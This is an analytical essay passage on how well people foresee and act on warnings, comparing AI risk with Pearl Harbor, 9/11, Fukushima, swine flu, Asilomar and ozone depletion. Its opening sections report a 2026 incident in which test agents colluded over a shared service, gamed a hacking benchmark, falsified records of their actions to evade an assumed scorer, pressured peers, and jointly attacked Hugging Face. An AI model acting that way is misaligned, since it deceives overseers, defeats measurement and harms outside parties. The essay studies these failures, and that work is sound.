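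All of these forecasts were about how capable AI would become and how soon. Predicting how it would misbehave is a separate skill, which an incident in July 2026 tested.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research study how the agents had behaved. METR's resulting *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. Its statements about what the agents believed or wanted are based on that text.

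The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets software with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve hidden data as proof of success. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. A few noticed traces of other agents in a software service that they all used. On 8 July one of them turned this service into a message board by leaving a request for help. Within five days about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

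According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents needed only about four hours to find a cheat that gave the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check how each agent had got its answer and fail those that had cheated. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get past this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up.

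The agents organised the work among themselves. One became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents looked for ways to fool the scorer, and others for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Several gave up their chance of passing so that the rest could learn something, sometimes under pressure from other agents.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents hoped to find records there of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 of them were taking part. Their reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned task, but joined because they thought it would help their peers. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many runs ended for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the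 next day. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. METR found falsified actions in at least 96 of the transcripts. All were small, obvious tests, though larger falsifications would have been harder to spot. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could redact what they wrote. They also had to rely on AI systems they describe as often unreliable for much of the reading.

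### Which features earlier writers had described

Wiener had described the agents' basic fault 66 years earlier. OpenAI used a passing score to measure how well the agents could hack. The agents pursued the score in every way they could find, including ways that made it worthless as a measurement. Wiener's phrase "nominal victory on points" describes this almost literally.

His point about the off switch also fits. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time that week, but it did not know it needed to. The agents had not manipulated their operators, as Good imagined, or behaved well until they were too strong to stop, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

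Earlier writers had also described machines working together. Turing mentioned machines that converse to sharpen their wits. In *AI 2027*, hundreds of thousands of copies of one model work together inside a company and secretly act against it, but not until September 2027. The scenario placed most capabilities too early but may have placed collusion too late, although the agents in July had a much narrower aim than the fictional ones. The scenario also included an AI that tried to get better ratings by hiding evidence that it had failed a task, but this was set in late 2025 and happened only "in a few rigged demos".

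The setting was less familiar. Most of these writers pictured an AI running a country's defences, advising its government or escaping confinement, rather than taking a routine test in which some of the questions had no answer.

They also did not anticipate the motive. The agents attacked a real company to find out how someone would grade their work, not to gain power. Some ended their own runs to benefit the group, which fits poorly with the common picture of an AI that protects its own existence. This is consistent with Bostrom's argument, since he expected a system to preserve itself only when that served its goal, but few readers of his book would have predicted that agents would volunteer to fail.

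The scale of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face surprised even people who had spent years imagining such things. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) points out that early accounts had suggested one or two agents were responsible. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had argued in 2022 that the usual ways of training AI would probably lead to an AI takeover, because models would learn to do whatever earned high ratings. Yet her *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) lists five things she was wrong about when the investigation began. She thought that only a few agents were involved, that they had wanted to steal answers, and that reports of agents leaving notes for one another might be garbled. She had not expected them to make sacrifices for one another, or to put so much effort into falsifying their records.

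At the end of August 2026, Cotra predicted that within six months leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

Hindsight can make the dangers of AI seem better predicted than they were, because people have written so much about AI going wrong that almost any accident will resemble something in it. A fairer standard is what a well-read person would have predicted for this test in June 2026. Such a person would probably have expected some cheating, because single agents had already edited tests or opened answer files they were not supposed to see. Hardly anyone would have predicted that 700 agents would jointly attack an outside company.

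### Two readings of the record

On a favourable reading, people recognised this threat decades before it existed, which no prey animal has ever done. Because people expected AI systems to misbehave, some organisations had staff who knew what to look for in the transcripts, and they published a detailed account about six weeks after the attack. This is good evidence against what ecologists call level 1 naivety, a failure to recognise a threat.

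On the less favourable reading, an engineer at OpenAI could not have learned from any of these warnings what to check. To prevent the attack that actually happened, engineers would have had to expect that agents might use a shared software service to talk to each other, or that an impossible task might push them into looking for accomplices. A general warning, like the general danger cues that prey respond to, can make people wary without showing them which defence will work.

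The second reading seems right about the details, but it overstates how much foresight was needed. Nobody had to predict the message board to cut hacking agents off completely from one another and from the internet. One commenter on Cotra's article asked what had stopped OpenAI from doing that. General warnings were enough to justify a rule requiring such isolation. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that physical confinement would fail against a superintelligent machine, which is a reason to be strict about confining weaker ones. The rule would have made realistic testing harder, because the agents could not have reached ordinary tools.

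OpenAI's systems also held more recent evidence than the literature did. METR reports, based on OpenAI's account, that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that on 26 June a model gained administrator access to the service that later carried the messages. METR did not investigate who at the company knew about this, or when. If somebody knew, OpenAI had a far more specific warning than Turing or Wiener could have given it, and did too little in response. If nobody knew, the company was like Wiener's patient with ataxia, able to act but lacking the information that would have prompted it to.

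## Why informed warnings often go unheeded

If anyone at OpenAI understood in June 2026 what the company's own agents were doing, OpenAI was one of many organisations that have had good evidence of a danger and done too little about it. Such cases matter to the comparison with naive prey because people failed to act on a danger that somebody had already imagined. An unheeded warning, strictly defined, is a specific, informed warning that reached people able to act and led to no adequate action before the harm. Pearl Harbor, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Fukushima nuclear accident are the usual examples, though they fit the definition unevenly and happened for different reasons.

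### Too many signals

Japanese aircraft attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, in Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. The attack killed more than 2,400 people, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. American codebreakers could read secret Japanese messages, and officials in Washington knew that war was close. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) tried to explain why the attack still surprised them.

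She answered that they had plenty of relevant information, which she called "signals", but could not pick it out from the irrelevant "noise". The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* summarises her evidence. Reports about Japan competed for attention with a vast number about the war in Europe. The decoded messages were so secret that only a few people saw them, and only briefly, and each reader assumed that the others had drawn the same conclusion. The armed forces had already gone on alert three times that year, in June, July and October. The last estimates before the attack did not include Pearl Harbor in their lists of likely targets.

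Pearl Harbor is only loosely a case of an unheeded warning, because Washington expected an attack somewhere else. The economist Thomas Schelling, in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, blamed a "poverty of expectations", meaning a fixation on familiar dangers rather than likely ones. Northridge, in a CIA article also called *Pearl Harbor*, looked instead at national stereotypes and wishful thinking. If he was right, organizing the evidence better would have helped less than Wohlstetter's account suggests, because officials would have misread even a clear signal.

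Wohlstetter thought that better intelligence would never bring certainty, and that governments had to make plans that could work without it. The CIA's reviewer, writing in the 1960s, found this too gloomy. He believed that postwar reforms had largely eliminated many of the problems she described.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 suggest that he was too optimistic. In the decades after Pearl Harbor, American analysts had developed a method for avoiding surprise. It was to imagine how an enemy might attack, work out what signs the preparations would leave, look for those signs, and strengthen defences against the worst possibilities. The 9/11 Commission, in *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of its report, found that nobody had applied this method to hijacked aircraft. Analysts who had done so would soon have noticed that the plotters' main difficulty was finding somebody who was willing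 to die and could fly a large jet, and flight schools would have been an obvious place to look for such a person.

In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorist interest in flight training in Arizona. In August, agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota, and the director of central intelligence received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". This evidence changed nothing because nobody had decided beforehand what it would mean.

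Several people had imagined something like the attack itself. In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American air travel, included a suicide hijacking in a list of scenarios. They judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Planners at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea, partly because they found it too unrealistic.

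Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House, pressed the government for months to decide how seriously it took al-Qaeda. A week before the September 11 attacks, which killed almost 3,000 people, he sent the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, a note asking her to imagine the day after a strike that had killed hundreds of Americans. Clarke later told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of threat warnings. He also accepted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had followed it at once.

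Much of this was level 2 naivety, the wrong response to a known enemy. Airline crews had trained for hijackers who wanted to negotiate. NORAD looked for hijacked aircraft coming from abroad. Al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before that day. The Commission concluded that two presidents had understood that it was dangerous, but not how many people it might kill, or how soon.

A company that runs tens of thousands of AI agents has a similar problem picking out warning signs, because most of what the agents write is harmless. Its staff would have to decide in advance which traces should make them stop a test. The analysts of 2001 had not set criteria for action in advance.

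### A tsunami estimate that needed more study

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, had a much more specific warning. According to a timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, TEPCO designed the plant's first defences for a water level of about 3.1 metres, based on the tsunami from the 1960 Chilean earthquake. It later raised them to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, using a tsunami assessment method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in 2002.

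A government earthquake research body published its own long-term assessment that year, which pointed to a larger danger. In 2008 TEPCO calculated what this would mean for the plant and found that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima would produce waves of 8.4 to 15.7 metres, as Japan Press Weekly (2011) reported. Employees told a senior executive, Sakae Muto, in June 2008 that a wave of more than 10 metres could swamp the plant, according to Asahi Asia & Japan Watch's *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008*. The Japan Disasters Digital Archive's *Document shows TEPCO recognized risk of huge tsunami at Fukushima plant* quotes an internal paper that called developing measures against a higher tsunami "indispensable". TEPCO asked the civil engineers to review the calculation methods and left the defences as they were.

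Outsiders also warned of the danger. In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government institute, told a regulatory panel that it was unacceptable to ignore new evidence about the Jogan tsunami, which had struck the same coast in the ninth century.

TEPCO gave its estimates to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011. The Hindu reported that Masaru Kobayashi, the regulator's head of earthquake safety, said he had never seen them before and had asked for a speedy response. On 11 March a tsunami of at least 13 metres hit the plant and knocked out its power.

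In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a TEPCO spokesman explained that the 2008 calculation was a trial. It used an 1896 earthquake from elsewhere on the coast because no comparable tsunami was on record off Fukushima. Another researcher had concluded that the Jogan evidence needed further surveys before anyone could apply it to the plant. Experts did disagree, and it was normal for an engineering company to ask a professional society to settle the matter.

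The commission that Japan's parliament set up to investigate the Fukushima accident called it "clearly man-made" and found that TEPCO and the regulators had deliberately postponed decisions, according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). The commission also found that the regulator had told operators they need not consider a station blackout, in which a plant loses its electricity supply, because the probability was small (Nuclear Engineering International, *A manmade accident*). The UN's nuclear agency later criticised TEPCO for not acting on the warnings, International Business Times reported.

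Japanese courts have mostly sided with the TEPCO executives who waited. In 2022 a district court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen, about $90 billion, but the Tokyo High Court overturned this in June 2025, finding that they could not have foreseen the tsunami (JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025)). The judges held that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). In March 2025 the Supreme Court had cleared two former executives of criminal responsibility, a decision reported with evident disapproval in *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* by CNIC, which campaigns against nuclear power.

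In the most recent ruling, in September 2026, a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay some evacuees a total of about 90 million yen but rejected their claim against the Japanese government (Zhang, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, Xinhua). The court thought the accident would have been hard to avoid even if the government had regulated TEPCO. This amounts to a claim about level 3, where the right response fails anyway.

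These judgments do not show that TEPCO was wise to wait. Courts reasonably require strong evidence before they make somebody pay damages or go to prison for failing to act, but a company can act on much weaker evidence when deciding whether to protect its backup generators.

### When preparing is worth the cost

How much weaker depends on what is at stake. Meteorologists and economists have a simple way to work this out, often called the cost-loss rule. Let *p* be the yearly probability of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and *C* the yearly cost of preparing. Preparation pays when

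*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

The left-hand side is the loss that preparation prevents in an average year.

Suppose that a flood would cost a city $10 billion, and that barriers costing $30 million a year would prevent 60% of the damage. The barriers are worth the money if the chance of a flood in a given year is above 0.5% ($30 million divided by $6 billion). At 0.5%, a flood comes once in 200 years on average, and in the other 199 the money looks wasted. An official who maintained the barriers for twenty years would spend $600 million and have a 90% chance of seeing no flood, in which case scrapping them would have looked prudent.

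The rule also applies when people object that an estimate is too uncertain to act on. Suppose half the experts put the yearly chance of a flood at 0.1%, the other half put it at 2%, and the city has no reason to trust one half more. The average is 1.05%, about twice the break-even point, so the city should build. More research is worth waiting for only if it will arrive soon and could change the decision. Until then, each year of delay costs the city about $33 million on average, after subtracting what it saves on barriers.

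For Fukushima, the damages that the district court once awarded give a rough idea of *L*. If the 2008 calculation described a once-in-a-thousand-years event, and precautions would have prevented half of a $90 billion loss, TEPCO could have justified spending up to $45 million a year. This estimate relies partly on hindsight, since nobody knew in 2008 how large the loss would be, and if the Osaka court is right about how little regulation could have done, *r* may have been well below a half. But TEPCO's public defence concerned the probability, on which experts disagreed, and with a potential loss this large, even a very low probability could justify some expense.

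The rule is hard to apply to loss of control over AI. If *L* includes human extinction, almost any value of *p* seems to justify almost any precaution, so the rule no longer helps officials tell a serious warning from a silly one. Nobody has a good estimate of *r* either. Officials then have little choice but to judge the people giving the warning.

### How to recognise a Cassandra

After he left government, Clarke returned to this problem in *Warnings* (2017), which he wrote with R. P. Eddy, who had also worked at the White House. The book is about people like Cassandra, the prophetess of Greek myth whose correct predictions nobody believed. Its first part describes disasters that an expert had predicted, including Hurricane Katrina and Fukushima, where the expert was Okamura. From these cases, Clarke and Eddy drew a set of questions they called the Cassandra coefficient.

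Clarke and Eddy found that people tend to dismiss a danger that has never occurred before, which they called "initial occurrence syndrome", and that officials are slow to act when many of them share responsibility. The typical Cassandra, a person whose accurate warning is ignored, was a proven expert who argued from data and felt personally responsible for getting the warning across, but often had an anxious or abrasive manner that put listeners off. Clarke and Eddy considered critics less trustworthy if they had a stake in the matter, or if they objected to the timing or strangeness of the claim without disputing its data.

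They then turned to warnings that were still unresolved in 2017, including those about pandemic disease and AI. Their possible Cassandra for AI was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had argued since the early 2000s that a machine much cleverer than people could destroy humanity unless its makers first learned how to give it the right goals. They thought his warning deserved a hearing but did not treat it as proved.

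Yudkowsky's case shows the limits of Clarke and Eddy's method. He warned of something that had never happened and sounded like science fiction, two features they associate with warnings being ignored, but many worthless warnings share them. Their questions about evidence should be more useful for telling good warnings from bad. In 2017, however, AI agents working in large numbers did not exist, so nobody could collect data on their behavior and Yudkowsky had to rely mainly on argument. By the time METR could read the transcripts of an attack, part of what he had warned about had already happened.

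Clarke and Eddy also drew their profile from people who turned out to be right. Some experts with the same record, data and sense of duty have turned out to be wrong, and Clarke and Eddy would have needed to study them too to know whether the profile works.

### Alarms that came to nothing

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole American population, and President Gerald Ford agreed. Hansen and Tickner write in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that they did so because new strains usually appeared at a low level late in one flu season and returned as an epidemic in the next, and because scientists knew of no new strain that had failed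 to cause a major epidemic. The programme stopped after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and the vaccinations led to some deaths.

Sencer would have done well on most of Clarke and Eddy's questions. He may also have made a reasonable bet. The programme's budget was $135 million, while the influenza pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, the programme was worth funding when the chance of a similar pandemic was above 7%, before counting harm from the vaccine. One of Sencer's advisers suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would have avoided most of that harm, but officials feared that they could not distribute the doses in time.

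The swine flu affair raises a difficulty for arguments from Pearl Harbor and Fukushima, because people remember warnings that came true and forget most of the others. Inquiries add to this effect. Governments set them up after disasters, and investigators who search the files for someone who predicted the disaster usually find one. Nobody does the same search for failed predictions of disasters that did not happen. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can also be forgotten, because there is no damage to investigate.

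The European Environment Agency's own collection of unheeded warnings had this problem. Every case study in the first volume, from 2001, was about a hazard that somebody should have acted on earlier, such as asbestos. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. For the second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), they commissioned the study by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner.

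Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases described as needless regulation. They found 88, most of them from just a few authors, and checked each against later scientific reviews. A case counted as a real false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified: the swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize against a crop disease that did not return.

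About a third of the other alleged false alarms turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, the science was still unsettled. The rest included precautions that had replaced one risk with another, and alarms that no government had acted on. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced and should not stop governments from taking precautions.

Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms depends heavily on how they define the term. In 1998 a small study suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. Large studies later found no link, but by then many British parents had refused the vaccine for their children. Hansen and Tickner leave this case out because no government restricted the vaccine, though by any ordinary meaning it was a false alarm, and a harmful one. In an article for the Cambridge Network, the Scientific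 Alliance, a campaign group that opposes much environmental regulation, objected more broadly that an alarm from environmental campaigners could never count as false until a regulator had acted on it, however weak the science.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) found fault with the other categories in an earlier version of the study, which reached the same total of four. He thought that checking how often precautions prove unnecessary was an excellent idea, but that the researchers had called many risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they sometimes treated a disputed statistical link as a proven cause. He argued that, with these standards, they could have missed some false alarms.

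The study shows that many well-known stories of needless panic are wrong. Even a perfect version of it, though, would not show how often warnings come true, so an official cannot use it to estimate the odds that the next one is right. Its 88 cases are complaints about regulation, collected mostly by critics of regulation, and a warning that everyone rightly ignored would rarely have been included. If all the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would also rise from four to more than thirty.

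To learn how often warnings prove right, somebody would have to list them as people made them and score every one later. The forecasting tournament of 2022 did this for predictions about AI. No similar list exists for the hundreds of thousands of threat reports that Clarke described. Without one, critics of officials who ignored a true warning cannot say how many equally plausible warnings those officials were right to ignore.

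### What risk registers leave out

Governments try to prioritize warnings by keeping official lists of risks, and the British government's is among the most developed. Its officials rank possible emergencies by likelihood and impact in a confidential National Security Risk Assessment and publish a version of it as the National Risk Register.

Two of the assessment's rules tend to exclude unprecedented dangers. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. The rules serve a purpose, because emergency planners have limited time and would otherwise have to consider every disaster anyone could think of.

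The likelihood floor is less of an obstacle to including AI risk than it looks. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly, which is five times the British floor. The two-year horizon is a bigger obstacle, because somebody who expects the danger to grow over decades may think it negligible for the next two years. That horizon makes sense for floods, which planners can prepare for fairly quickly once they know which rivers to watch, but little sense for risks that take more than two years to prepare for, as training specialists or passing new laws often does.

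Officials who have to put a number on each risk's likelihood may also find it easier to leave out a risk that has no precedent. They can estimate the chance of a flood from past floods, but for something that has never happened they have to rely on judgement, and experts on AI disagree enormously.

In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition of the national risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2025 edition mentions AI as a "chronic risk", the government's term for a medium- or long-term challenge rather than a sudden emergency. He said the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate AI risk register that does include loss of control, but he did not promise to add loss of control to the national register (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*,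 2026).

The British government has therefore recognised the danger and is not naive at level 1. The label still matters, because Jarvis himself said that the scenarios in the national register are there to inform emergency preparedness. A chronic risk gets analysis and policy, but nobody has to work out who would take charge on the first night of a crisis. Five months after his answer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over a few days, which is much more like an emergency than a long-term trend.

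Ranking a risk first does not guarantee good preparation either. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the resulting plans did not allow for people spreading a disease before they had symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios the government once used for national emergency planning involved terrorism. Officials who prepare for the last disaster, or for the standard version of the next one, can easily end up at level 2.

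Mengesha and colleagues want governments to start with what they would need to be able to do, and to worry less about likelihood. A planner can imagine that an unreleased AI model has copied itself onto rented computers, and ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and whether anyone would have the legal power to shut the computers down. The planner can answer these questions without estimating a probability, but a government still has to consider probability when it decides how much to spend on the answers.

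### Whether voters reward prevention

Ministers who accept a warning and find that it passes the cost-loss rule may still hesitate because they need votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether American voters reward governments that prepare for disasters. It compared presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties with federal spending there on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters. The study compared each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between counties could not produce the result.

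Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending but, on average, did not respond to preparedness spending. They also estimated that a dollar of preparedness spending saved more than $7 in damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. By their account, politicians neglected this investment because voters gave them no reason to make it.

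Healy and Malhotra suggested several reasons for the pattern. Relief often arrives as a cheque to a particular person, while a flood wall protects everybody a little. Relief also gets news coverage. The benefits of a flood wall may come years after the politician who built it has left office, and even then residents cannot see the damage it prevented.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters do not care about prevention. They point out that election results do not measure what people want, because voters cannot reward spending they have never heard of. They surveyed about 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023. When asked to choose between disaster prevention and relief, 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their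 Political Party*. Majorities still supported more prevention when the question mentioned higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Many respondents brought up prevention in their own words before the survey mentioned it, which makes it less likely that they were just giving the respectable answer.

People may be more generous in a survey than in a polling booth, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at ballot measures on disaster prevention. These passed as often as other measures. That is encouraging, although campaigners tend to put a measure on the ballot when they think it can win. The survey's respondents came from a commercial panel rather than a random sample of the population, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 49 percentage points.

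Both findings can be true. People may sincerely want prevention and still fail to reward it, because nobody tells them when it happens. A president who looks only at election results would be discouraged whether voters were indifferent or uninformed, but the remedy differs. Politicians would have to change indifferent voters' minds or act against their wishes, whereas they could gain from uninformed voters by publicising the flood wall. Gilens and colleagues cite research finding that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention, so some legislators may be avoiding a policy that would help them.

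The surveys covered natural disasters and epidemics, which most Americans have lived through or seen on the news. An official seeking money to prepare for a loss of control over AI could not count on the same support, because voters would have to pay for protection against something they have never seen, on the word of experts who disagree.

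## Threats that were acted on before they did harm

Governments and scientists have sometimes taken precautions against dangers they had never seen. These cases are the best evidence that foresight separates people from naive prey. In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. That year he asked whether such successes could be expected again, and whether the world's elites, meaning its main decision-makers, would "navigate the creation of AI just fine" without special efforts from people who worried about it.

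Muehlhauser made a case for hope and credited its structure to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk. He argued that elites will probably see advanced AI coming, because new ideas take years to refine and performance in fields such as computer vision and robotics has mostly improved smoothly. If they do, they will probably take safety measures, and those measures will probably work, partly because early AI systems could help solve the safety problems of later ones. He cited effective action against asteroids and heavy spending on climate change as evidence that elites respond to visible dangers, and added that AI, unlike climate change, would threaten the elites themselves.

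Muehlhauser did not endorse this argument. He thought elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving without visible signals, and the safety measures would probably be insufficient. In *Elites and AI*, a later collection of opinions, his own answer was "probably not".

His worry about signals now looks less pressing, since 700 agents attacking a company is a visible signal, although a worse failure could still come without one. The open questions are whether people in power act on what they see, and whether they do enough. MIRI asked a researcher, Jonah Sinick, to look for historical parallels. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) reports that he found the 2008 financial crisis mildly discouraging, because many powerful people failed to prevent it even though it hurt them. He thought the response to ozone depletion might have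 been surprisingly swift, but he had studied it only briefly.

Cases in which people averted a threat can show what they needed in order to act early, including how much they already knew about similar dangers. A collection of these cases cannot show how often foresight works, because the cases were chosen for their outcome, as they are in a collection of unheeded warnings.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

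In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA, and they began to worry about it almost at once. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people debated the hazards until midnight, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had lectured there on his plan to build a molecule containing DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, feared that such molecules might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he stopped the project.

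By the summer of 1973 other researchers had made the technique much easier. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains that these included giving bacteria types of antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have. Everybody observed the request, although no law backed it. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists, and most of the scientists agreed to resume the work under strict rules.

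The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines the following year. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how the guidelines required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The safest experiments needed only standard laboratory practice, while the riskiest needed airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. For some experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants.

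No accident with recombinant DNA had prompted any of these steps, and the field lost about seven months of work on the suspended experiments. But biologists already had long experience of dangerous microbes. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a 1976 count of 3,921 infections caught in laboratories, about 4% of them fatal. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for MIRI, points out that a new germ would probably still have required gloves, quarantine and hospitals. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away, because they had enough to do with the experiments that were already possible.

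The danger from recombinant DNA turned out to be almost nonexistent. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that scientists had done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The most famous example of scientific foresight was therefore a false alarm, although the response to it did little harm and improved laboratory safety in general. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists of 1975 should have known that the danger was so small.

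Nobody can say, then, whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. The weakened bacteria also proved hardier than their makers had believed. Grace gives the example of an organism that escapes about once a month, and better procedures that halve the rate. If the organism causes stomach aches, the procedures prevent half of them, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay its destruction by about a month. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that nobody could recapture after it had escaped, since halving the rate of escapes would mostly postpone the disaster.

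### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and many other products. They worked out that because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Albritton explains in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that a single chlorine fragment can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules before something removes it.

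In 1977 Congress allowed the US Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer, without waiting for proof. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans the next year. World production of CFCs dipped, then began to rise again as other uses grew. In March 1985, governments agreed in Vienna to share information and monitor the problem, but not to limit CFCs.

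Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by 1999.

Whether the Montreal Protocol counts as foresight depends on how much the discovery of the "ozone hole" contributed to it. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says the discovery spurred governments on. The chief American negotiator, Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told the Senate that most scientists at the time considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Albritton likewise reports that nobody offered it as a reason for the treaty. The negotiators relied instead on forecasts that the world would lose about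 a tenth of its ozone within 75 years if CFC emissions kept growing by 3% a year.

Benedick had an interest in presenting his treaty as foresight, and the ozone hole could have alarmed ministers and voters without appearing among the official arguments. The spray-can ban and the Vienna agreement are clearer examples of early action, but they achieved less. Governments agreed to eliminate CFCs only after a scientific panel had confirmed in March 1988 that CFCs were destroying ozone, over Antarctica and elsewhere. Forecasts may have been enough to win a cut of one half, but a full phase-out required evidence of damage. The negotiators had at least made the treaty easy to strengthen by writing regular scientific reviews into it.

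The models had also failed to predict the most dramatic ozone loss, which occurred over Antarctica. Chlorine there had more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone, but once it passed about 2 parts per billion, ozone collapsed each spring. According to Benedick, American and Japanese satellites had not reported the collapse because their software discarded readings so far below what the models predicted. In other accounts, the American data showed the drop but nobody had analysed them yet.

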